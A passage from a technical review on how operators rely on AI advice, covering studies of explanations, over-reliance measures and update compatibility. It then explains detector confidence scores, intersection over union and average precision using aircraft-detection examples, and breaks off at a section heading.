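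The word-scoring system is far simpler than a language-model assistant. Schuff and colleagues chose it because its word scores determine its decisions, whereas a language model would have needed a separate explanation that might not match its computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls such an explanation plausible if people find it coherent, faithful if it reflects the model's computation, and useful if it helps people reach their goal. Plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence in a model's answers.

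People use the reasons given for one answer to predict the next, so a false explanation can lead them to predict wrongly. An operator who is wrongly told that an assistant chose an airport for its long runway will expect the assistant to prefer long runways next time.

Assistants are also harder to test because they answer in free text. Hardly any forecast will match an answer word for word, so researchers have to decide which answers count as the same. Many can also give different answers to the same question. The experiment with noise suggests that people may not notice how much this variation harms their forecasts, but that finding still needs testing with language models.

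### Learning where a system fails

An operator supervising a system mainly needs to know which outputs to check. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. They used an online game, in which an AI system labels objects as defective or not, to study how people learn this boundary. The true labels were random, so players could not learn the task itself, only when to believe the AI.

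The AI was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting everything earned nothing on average, since 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0. A player who had worked out, for example, that the AI failed on blue squares could compute those and accept the rest, for an average of 3.2 cents per object. Players learned the boundary between the AI's correct and wrong answers more easily when it involved few features and when the errors were not random.

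The game gave players ideal conditions for learning because one object in five produced an error and feedback was immediate. A pilot using a traffic detector encounters errors less often and may never find out about an aircraft that both missed.

Training before use can make up for part of this. Instructors can explain the operational design domain and the system's known weak spots, and show many errors in a short time. They can have operators predict outputs before seeing them, which would expose the false confidence that Schuff and colleagues found. A questionnaire about how well operators think they understand the system would not reveal it.

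Random practice cases are a poor way to show operators rare errors. If a condition that causes failure occurs in 1% of cases, an operator who practises on 20 random cases has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Instructors can deliberately include such cases, but operators may then overestimate how often errors occur. Instructors also cannot demonstrate failures that the developer has not discovered, and practice cannot make random errors predictable.

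Operators also have to apply what they learned at the right moment, which many pilots in the diversion study did not do. The order in which a display presents information may help them do this. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided, with advice from an AI system, whether to land a probe on Mars. After a training video and six practice rounds, each participant judged ten landings. In one of the study's two phases, each with 90 people, the AI was right in only 60% of cases and failed under a particular, undisclosed condition.

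Some participants first saw information about satellites, weather and the angle of entry, while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. All of them recorded their own decision before seeing the AI's. Those who began with the wider situation were better at working out where the AI failed. But they had no time limit, whereas a pilot with seconds to avoid a collision cannot study the situation first.

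### Updates that move the errors

An update can make an operator's knowledge of the error boundary out of date. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that it is reliable for elderly patients and stops checking its predictions for them. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients.

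They tested this in the game by raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some players, the new errors all fell within the old boundary. For example, an AI that used to fail on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. These players earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the more accurate AI failed on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Because these players had to learn the boundary again, they earned less than players whose AI had stayed at 80%.

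A compatibility score measures how far an update preserves the old successes:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the doctor's old system was right about 95 patients out of 100. The new one is right about 98, and both its errors are on patients the old one got right. The score is 93/95, or about 0.98. Those two errors could still do harm, because the doctor is least likely to check those patients. Interpreting a high score therefore also requires knowing what operators have learned to rely on.

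Compatibility scores can also be much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training sets improved every model, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the updated model got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

Developers can reduce the problem during training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss, *L*, which grows with its errors. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

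*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

*D* is the same loss counted only on cases the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. In their tests, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

Developers can look for any remaining new errors before release by running both versions on the same test cases. Operators can then practise on the kinds of case that the new version handles worse before they start using it.

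## How explanations affect trust and reliance

Training cannot prepare operators for every error a system will make, so they have to judge many outputs as they arrive. Designers hope explanations will help operators accept outputs backed by sound reasons and question those backed by weak ones. But explanations may also just make people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends. If the system is usually right, either effect leads to more correct decisions, so researchers who count only correct decisions cannot tell the two effects apart.

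### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two effects by asking people to decide twice. People first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. The first answer matters because someone who agrees with correct advice might have given the same answer without it. Schemmer and colleagues count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two shares:

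- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the AI's answer. A low value means under-reliance.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps their own answer. A low value means over-reliance.

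Suppose an analyst decides whether each of 100 aerial images shows a vehicle. The analyst's first answer is right for 70 images, and the AI's advice is right for 75. They agree on 55 images, 50 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and the analyst keeps those answers. They disagree on the other 45. The table compares three imaginary displays.

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
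|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice (25 cases) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps own correct answer (20 cases) | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| RAIR | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RSR | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Final answers that match the advice | 71 | 89 | 79 |
| Final answers that are right | 74 | 76 | 86 |

With the persuasive explanation, the analyst gets two more answers right than with no explanation, but gives up 14 correct answers instead of 6. This explanation also produces the most agreement with the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports agreement as a separate measure, which shows how much people rely on a system but not how well they do so.

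Asking people for a first answer may change how they use the advice, as it seemed to in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Many researchers don't ask for one and instead report how often people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. These percentages include cases in which the person agreed with the AI from the start, so they are not comparable with RAIR and RSR.

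Perfect scores are not always possible. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if all of a system's errors were random and undetectable, a person less accurate than the system would do best to accept all of its advice.

### More acceptance, right or wrong

In early experiments, explanations often seemed to improve decisions, but the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and about 75% with the AI. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their score.

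For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues chose tasks at which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument. Each group had about 100 people after screening.

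On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and score were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, people with explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

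Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes may have taught participants to rely on the AI less.

The same pattern appears with newer AI systems. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. The language model GPT-5.1 gave them advice based on photographs and technical details, and was right 75% of the time. People accepted correct advice more often when it came with a written explanation (74.6%, compared with 69.9% without one), but they did not reject wrong advice significantly more or less often (37.7% with an explanation, 40.0% without).

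Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details. This made them accept more advice, both right and wrong, and the share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 41.9% to 35.8%. The display changed their decisions only when the two verdicts agreed, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was just as likely to be wrong when its verdicts agreed as when they differed. In other settings, agreement can be good evidence if the sources are independent, as when a camera and a transponder place an aircraft in the same position.

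Even with explanations and separate verdicts, these people were right only 66.9% of the time, while accepting all of the AI's advice would have made them right 75% of the time. One could argue that they should therefore have accepted more of it, but this holds only if the AI stays as accurate as it was in the test. An operator used to accepting its advice offers little protection when conditions change and it starts to fail.

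### A staged puzzle and a drone alert

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In it, 27 students worked on visual puzzles, picking one of eight pictures to fill the gap in a grid of shapes. For each puzzle, the students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time, and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

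| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy but not their confidence. They then saw an explanation, either a text by a language model or a heatmap (a coloured saliency map), which made them more confident without improving their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, the students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. The sample is small, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

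Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied a task closer to an operator's work. They asked 57 people with some knowledge of AI to check a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Each person judged 20 of its verdicts, 14 right and 6 wrong, before and after using the display. The participants were split into three equal groups. One group saw no explanation. Another had a dashboard with charts of the features behind each verdict and a tool for changing the features' values. The third could question a language model, which drew on the same analyses as the dashboard and answered in plain sentences.

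| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts accepted | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

When the system contradicted a correct first answer, people with the chat kept their answer only about one time in nine. They still made more correct decisions than people without explanations, because the system was usually right. Accepting all 20 of the system's verdicts would have scored 70%, so their checking added almost nothing. They nevertheless rated the chat slightly more useful than people with the dashboard rated the dashboard.

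Nguyen and colleagues report that all four differences were statistically significant. The evidence for the rise in RAIR is weaker than for the fall in RSR, because individual scores varied widely and each group had only 19 people. The researchers suggest that fluent answers made it easier to accept the system's verdicts without looking at the data. The participants were not professional drone operators, who might have been more sceptical.

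*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found in an experiment that explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based only on important features. But they lowered RSR by an estimated 1% to 25% compared with no explanation.

### Where explanations improved decisions

The strongest evidence for explanations comes from professionals doing their normal work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had factory workers at Siemens inspect images of electronic products for defects. Each worker judged 200 images with the help of an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers saw only the score, while others also saw a heatmap, which coloured the places where the AI located a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung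 lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heatmap.

Performance here is balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of healthy and faulty cases that people judged correctly.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
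| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers with heatmaps accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6%. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without the heatmap.

The radiologists also improved without taking longer, but for a different reason. They accepted more of the correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice. Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms, which still spares patients unnecessary tests.

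Cohen and colleagues also found a case where explanations helped people catch errors. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right on six. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its written explanation were right 72.5% of the time. The explanation raised acceptance of correct advice from 62.5% to 89.2%. When the advice was wrong, students found the right answer 27.5% of the time without the explanation and 47.5% of the time with it, which is still less than half.

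### How easily a person can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation may help only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The factory result fits this argument well. The heatmap pointed to a place on the product, and every worker had a picture of a faultless product for comparison. If the AI marked a component as missing when it was there, the worker could reject the advice in seconds.

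A heatmap on an X-ray also shows where to look, but the radiologist still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. The heatmap may make a harmless shadow look more suspicious, much as the red marking made a harmless wet runway hard for pilots to ignore.

The difference between the puzzles and the logic questions may have a similar cause. Readers can check each step of a written argument against the text of the question, but to check an explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to match descriptions of shapes to the picture. In a larger puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 students, those who read such explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

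Written arguments do not always help, however. In the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people worse at dealing with wrong advice. One of the researchers had written an argument for every wrong option, in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. Cohen and colleagues reused the expert explanations from that experiment, and students who saw them were right only 55.5% of the time. A careful reader may find flaws in a language model's argument for a wrong answer, whereas a person writing a convincing argument will try to leave none.

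None of these experiments varied only the ease of checking. The factory workers and the students also differed in expertise, and their AI systems differed in accuracy. Ease of checking is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the different results.

This reasoning supports using the zoomed image of the target on a traffic display, as long as the aircraft is close enough to recognise. A diversion recommendation is harder to check. Pilots can confirm the runway length and flying time the software lists, but they cannot use the list to check a factor it leaves out, such as the traffic at Hanover. An explanation can make a recommendation look thoroughly checked when only the listed factors have been checked.

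### Other sources of trust

EASA treats explanation as one of several things that affect an operator's trust. Its 2024 concept paper also lists the operator's general experience and beliefs, the system's maturity and predictability, earlier good results with it, and the assurance work behind it. The quality of the interaction also matters. EASA warns that if the system responds poorly or unreliably, operators may lose so much trust that they turn it off.

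Some of these are better grounds for trust than others. Good results, for example, are evidence only for the conditions in which they occurred.

EASA remarks that a malfunction warning will not raise trust. A test that scored explanations by how much trust they produce would therefore count such a warning as a failure, even if it improved reliance. For example, if the display warns that the sun is dazzling the camera, the pilot should trust the display less and look outside more until the aircraft turns away from the sun.

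Trust ratings are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Sun found that people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often (r = 0.43), but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who used the AI's explanations in their decisions tended to report more reliance, and those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less.

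General warnings about a system's limits may not reduce trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in Britain an AI system that assessed photographs of skin lesions for cancer. One group first received only basic information. Another first saw examples of confident and unconfident predictions, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the result. Participants then rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions.

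Telling people about this weakness did not make them more cautious. The group that was told gave an average rating of about 73 out of 100, compared with about 67 for the group with basic information. The warning may not have caused the difference, since people who saw similar examples without it gave ratings of about 71, which was not significantly different from either group.

The particular predictions people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust departed from the system's actual performance, while the information given beforehand added about 3%. Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, but participants did not find out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from. They also only gave ratings and did not have to accept or reject a diagnosis.

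If the display shows a warning while the sun is in the camera's view, the pilot can tell which detections to doubt. A line in the manual such as "Performance may be reduced in low sun" is too general for the pilot to work this out on a particular flight.

### Making people think first

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reviews experiments in which most participants paid little attention to explanations. Those who did pay attention often felt they understood the system, in one case even when the explanations contained no useful information.

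One response to over-reliance is to make people do some of the thinking before they can use the AI's advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In its simplest form, people must give their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Miller reports that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in 2021. The designs slightly reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but overall performance did not differ significantly. Participants liked the forcing designs least, probably because they took more effort.

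Answering first can also make people reluctant to change their minds. In the staged puzzle experiment, when the AI disagreed with students, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they were least sure of their own, but only 36% of the time if they were most sure. Keeping their answer is sensible if their confidence is justified, but a confident operator who is wrong may reject help they need.

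Another approach is to show the case for an alternative answer. Bansal and colleagues tested a display that always explained the AI's recommended answer and, when the AI's confidence was low, also explained the second most likely answer. In a beer review, for example, it would then highlight both praise and criticism. People accepted fewer of the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their final answers were no more accurate than with the confidence score alone. People who doubted a recommendation still had to work out the right answer themselves.

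Miller goes further and proposes often leaving out the recommendation. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person suggests possible answers and the system gives evidence for and against each one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see which findings support it and which count against it, and could then ask about other diseases. Miller argues that this matches how experts work, since they quickly think of a few likely answers and then test them. They also can't accept a recommendation blindly, because the system doesn't give one.

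The proposal is an untested framework, and it would not remove every source of over-reliance. People may still look only at evidence for the answer they already prefer, and the system can present only the evidence it has, as in the diversion study.

All these designs take time as well as effort. The Siemens workers had 35 minutes for 200 images, so giving a first answer would add almost 17 minutes if it took five seconds per image. A factory might accept that delay for the few images on which the AI is unsure, but not for all of them, and a pilot avoiding a collision has no time for an extra step. Miller recommends his approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options.

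Operators can sometimes do this thinking before they need the answer, as several pilots in the diversion study did when they picked a possible airport during normal flight.

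## Intersection over union and the confidence score of a detector

An operator with no time to study an explanation can still glance at the confidence score on a detector's display. In many detectors, this score depends partly on how well the bounding box fits the object, although people easily read it as just the chance that the detection is right.

Engineers measure the fit with intersection over union (IoU). It compares the box the detector predicts with the true box, usually one that a person has drawn around the object:

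IoU = area shared by both boxes / area the two boxes cover together

IoU is 0 if the boxes do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. Engineers can calculate it only in testing, where someone has marked the true boxes. No one marks them in flight, so a display can show a pilot at most the detector's own estimate of the IoU.

### The effect of a five-pixel error

Suppose a predicted box has the right size but lies *d* pixels too far to one side. If the object is *w* pixels wide, the two boxes share a strip *w* − *d* pixels wide and together cover a strip *w* + *d* pixels wide. Their height cancels out:

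IoU = (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*)

The table shows the result for an error of five pixels. Two rows use the earlier example of an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan.

| Width of the object | IoU |
|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.33 |
| 13 pixels (the aircraft at 3 kilometres) | 0.44 |
| 20 pixels | 0.60 |
| 38 pixels (the aircraft at 1 kilometre) | 0.77 |
| 200 pixels | 0.95 |

If engineers require an IoU of at least 0.5, the same five-pixel error makes the detection fail at 3 kilometres and pass at 1 kilometre. The difference hardly matters to the pilot, because five pixels correspond to less than a tenth of a degree, and a pilot who looks in that direction will see the aircraft just as well. Even an error of 13 pixels, which reduces the IoU at 3 kilometres to 0, is only about 0.2 degrees.

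*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this among the weaknesses of IoU. IoU penalises missed pixels more in small objects. It also ignores the distance between boxes, so a box just beside the aircraft and a box on the far side of the image both score 0. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) describes variants of IoU that correct this by including the distance between the boxes' centres or corners.

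The true boxes also contain errors. If a person draws the box around a 13 by 13 pixel target one pixel too large on every side, a perfect prediction gets an IoU of 169/225, or 0.75.

### From IoU to average precision

A detection counts as a hit if its category is right and its IoU with a true box is above a threshold, most often 0.5. Otherwise it is a false detection. If two boxes match the same object, only one counts as a hit. Precision is the share of detections that are hits, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

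Precision and recall both depend on the cut-off, the lowest score that engineers accept. Average precision combines the results for all cut-offs in one number. Engineers sort the detections from the whole test from highest to lowest score, go down the list, and calculate precision and recall after each one. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In its simplest form, it is the sum of the precision values at each correct detection, divided by the number of real objects.

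Suppose the test images contain four aircraft and the detector puts out five boxes.

| Score | IoU with a real aircraft | Precision so far (threshold 0.5) | Precision so far (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 1/1, hit | 1/1, hit |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 2/2, hit | 1/2 |
| 0.70 | 0 (a bird) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 3/4, hit | 2/4, hit |
| 0.30 | 0 (a cloud) | 3/5 | 2/5 |

With a threshold of 0.5, average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 0.69. With a threshold of 0.75, it falls to (1 + 0.5)/4, or 0.38, although the detector's output is the same. The detector never finds the fourth aircraft, which limits the result in both cases.

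Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all categories. COCO, a widely used benchmark of everyday photographs, also averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice of threshold can change how good a detector looks. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) compared their detector with RetinaNet. At a threshold of 0.5, the two were almost equal, with YOLOv3 at 57.9% and RetinaNet at 59.1%. At 0.75, YOLOv3 scored 34.4% and RetinaNet 42.3%, because YOLOv3's boxes fitted less closely. Redmon and Farhadi questioned whether a closer fit was worth rewarding, since people notice a wrong label much more easily than a slightly shifted box.

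They also point out that average precision depends only on the order of the scores within each category. If the detector in the example halved all its scores, its average precision would stay at 0.69, but the pilot would see 0.3 instead of 0.6. The false detection of a cloud does not affect the result either, because it ranks below the last hit. The detector could add a hundred more false boxes with even lower scores without changing its average precision.

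Average precision is useful for comparing algorithms, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that it says relatively little about how well a particular configuration performs. If the display in the example shows only detections with scores of 0.5 or more, the pilot sees three aircraft and a bird, and one aircraft is missing. Precision and recall at that cut-off are both 75%, which describes the pilot's situation better than the average precision of 0.69.

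### What the score is made of

A detector's score can be the probability of a category, the probability that any object is present (often called objectness), or a prediction of the box's IoU. Many detectors multiply two or more of these.

The mixture goes back to the original YOLO detector, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, designed to find all objects in an image in a single pass. YOLO divides the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and predicts two boxes for each cell. For every box, the network puts out one confidence value, which the researchers defined as:

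confidence = Pr(object) × IoU

During training, the target for this value is the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, or 0 if the cell contains no object. Another output gives the probability of each category on the assumption that there is an object. YOLO multiplies the two to get the final score:

score = Pr(category | object) × Pr(object) × IoU = Pr(category) × IoU

A score of 0.6 can therefore arise in very different ways.

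| Category, if there is an object | Any object | IoU | Score | Meaning for a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | There may be nothing there |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Something is there, but its type is uncertain |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | An aircraft is there, but the box fits loosely |

The pilot has reason to doubt that there is any traffic only in the first case. The display could not distinguish this case from the third, because the network learns the product of objectness and IoU as a single number.

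A confidence score that includes IoU will also tend to be lower for distant aircraft, because a small error in position lowers the IoU of a small box far more than that of a large one. This happens even when the detector's estimated probability that an object is present is the same. A pilot could misread the lower score as a sign that an aircraft is less likely to be there.

YOLOv3, a later version, changed the objectness target to 1 for the template box that overlaps an object most, regardless of how closely the box fits. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) describes this as a change from a soft label to a hard one. The confidence score still ranges from 0 to 1, but its objectness part no longer predicts IoU.

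Redmon and Farhadi also replaced softmax with an independent score for each category, so the scores no longer have to add up to 1. This suits overlapping labels such as "woman" and "person". A traffic detector built this way could give the same box 0.9 for "aircraft" and 0.8 for "helicopter" without contradiction.

### Duplicate boxes and predicted IoU

Detectors often put out several boxes for one object. The usual way to remove the duplicates, non-maximum suppression, has three steps:

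1. Keep the box with the highest score.
2. Delete every other box whose IoU with it is above a set limit.
3. Repeat with the boxes that are left.

Here IoU compares two predicted boxes, so the software can calculate it during use. A high value suggests that both boxes mark the same object, but is not evidence that either is correct. The method can also delete the box of a second aircraft flying close to the first.

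When non-maximum suppression ranks duplicate boxes by category score, it often keeps a less accurately placed box and deletes a better one. *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of only 0.217 between category score and IoU among a standard detector's boxes that had an IoU above 0.5 with a real object. When several boxes marked the same object, non-maximum suppression deleted more than half of those with an IoU above 0.9.

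The researchers attribute the weak correlation between confidence and IoU to training. A detector learns to treat every box above a certain IoU as a positive example, so boxes with IoUs of 0.55 and 0.95 can have the same target. Training on that target does not lead the network to give the better box a higher score.

IoU-Net adds a part to the network that predicts each box's IoU from the image. This part is trained on true boxes that have been randomly moved and resized, excluding those whose IoU fell below 0.5. The correlation between predicted and actual IoU was 0.617, which is much better than for the category score but still leaves considerable error for an individual box.

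IoU-Net then ranks duplicates by predicted IoU. Suppose two boxes mark the same aircraft:

| | Category score | Predicted IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Box B | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Ordinary non-maximum suppression keeps Box A, whereas IoU-Net keeps Box B, which is better positioned, and gives it the higher of the two category scores, 0.9. The score shown beside Box B therefore comes from Box A, which the software has deleted.

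Another approach merges both quantities into one score. *IoU-aware Single-stage Object Detector for Accurate Localization* (2019) reports that this raised average precision by 1.1% to 2.2% on one benchmark, and by 2.0% to 4.2% at IoU thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. The merged score ranks boxes better, but the operator can no longer tell whether a low score reflects uncertainty about the category or about the box's fit.

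### How detectors of 2025 and 2026 form their scores

SAM 3, a model that Meta released in November 2025, marks every object in an image that matches a short phrase. Its score has two parts. According to *SAM 3* (2025), a presence score covers the whole image and estimates whether the thing in question appears anywhere in it, while each candidate also has an object score for ranking how well it matches. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) gives the formula for candidate *i*:

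*s*ᵢ = σ(*d*ᵢ) × σ(*p*)

Here *d*ᵢ is the candidate's raw value, *p* is the raw value for the image, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)) converts each into a number between 0 and 1. SAM 3 keeps detections with a score of 0.5 or more.

Suppose a candidate has an object score of 0.8. If the presence score is 0.9, their product is 0.72 and SAM 3 keeps the detection. If the presence score is 0.6, the product is 0.48 and SAM 3 discards it. Because the presence score is the network's estimate for the whole scene, a low one can remove every detection in the image at once.

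A score may also include IoU without a separate output for it. *WildDet3D* (2026) describes a model that locates objects in three dimensions and largely follows SAM 3 in how it learns to draw flat boxes. When a predicted box matches a real object, the training target for its category score is:

*t* = *p*^0.25 × IoU^0.75

In this formula, *p* is the probability the network currently predicts. If *p* is 0.9 and the box has an IoU of 0.6, the target is about 0.66, much closer to the IoU than to the probability. The network learns to predict this mixture from the image alone, and in use its output looks like an ordinary probability.

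YOLO26 has no separate objectness score (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, *Ultralytics YOLO26*, 2026). Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score for each category. Training aims to pair high category scores with well-placed boxes, so the score carries some information about how well the box fits the object.

YOLO26 can produce detections through either of two branches. The default branch is trained to produce one box per object. It selects at most 300 boxes per image by category score, without comparing their overlap. The other branch produces 8,400 candidates and needs non-maximum suppression. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, reports an mAP on COCO of 40.1% to 56.9% for the default branch and 40.9% to 57.5% for the other, depending on model size.

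Some hardware does not support the operations that the default branch needs, so the conversion software automatically switches to the other branch. A cut-off that engineers chose for one branch may let through more or fewer false detections on the other. Engineers should therefore test the version that operators will use, on the hardware that will run it.

### Equal IoU, different consequences

A box that covers half of an object and nothing outside it has an IoU of 0.5, because the intersection is half the object's area and the union is the whole object. A box twice the object's size that contains it also has an IoU of 0.5, because the object fills half the box. For a system that steers around obstacles, the first box leaves half the obstacle outside the area to avoid, while the second causes a wider detour than necessary.

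In the air, the size of the box could also affect when a warning is given. Suppose a single-camera system estimates distance from the width of the box, assuming a 10-metre wingspan. Another aircraft is 3 kilometres away and approaching head-on, and both aircraft are flying at 100 knots.

| Box | IoU | Estimated distance | Estimated time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 3 km | 29 seconds |
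| Half as wide | 0.5 | 6 km | 58 seconds |
| Twice as wide | 0.5 | 1.5 km | 15 seconds |

The narrow box could delay the pilot's turn, while the wide one could make it more abrupt than necessary. A system that measures distance another way would not make this error.

People also prefer some boxes to others with the same IoU. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues, 2022) reports four online studies with more than 70 participants, who compared boxes that were too large or too small but had the same IoU. At IoU values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, participants preferred the large boxes. At 0.9, they chose "no preference" most often, or about as often as the large boxes. When an object had a recognisable front, they preferred a box that covered it. Many participants were members of research groups or the researchers' peers,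 and participants judged the boxes without using them for a task.

People also find it hard to judge IoU by eye. Redmon and Farhadi quote an earlier image-labelling study whose researchers found it "surprisingly difficult" to train people to distinguish an IoU of 0.3 from 0.5. With the usual threshold, a box with an IoU of 0.3 would be a false detection and one with 0.5 would be on the border of a hit. The remark comes from experience with training labellers and includes no figure for how often people confused the two, but it suggests that operators cannot reliably check a detector's fit just by looking at the box.

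Whether a loose box does harm depends on the task. De Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, asked people online to count sea creatures in aquarium photographs. About 36 people took part in each version of the test. The researchers made the boxes themselves to control the errors.

| Display | Mean counting error | Mean time per image | Trust, out of 100 |
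|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 s | not measured |
| Accurate boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 s | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to an IoU of 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 s | 62.5 |
| Extra false boxes, as many as the real ones | 2.5 | 21.9 s | 28.8 |
| Half of the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 s | 23.9 |
| Accurate dots instead of boxes | 0.7 | 15.8 s | 57.7 |

Shifting the boxes had no significant effect on accuracy or trust, but people took almost 13 seconds longer per image. False and missing boxes made their counts less accurate and cut their trust by more than half. De Witte and colleagues conclude that developers of detectors for human users should care more about precision and recall than about IoU.

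This conclusion applies to counting, where a box's position matters little as long as each creature has one. It may also apply to a traffic display that only tells the pilot where to look, but it would not apply to a system that calculates distance or a safe path from the box's edges. The result for dots is also relevant to cockpits, since the proposed traffic symbols mark an aircraft's position without outlining it.

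### Safety-oriented alternatives to IoU

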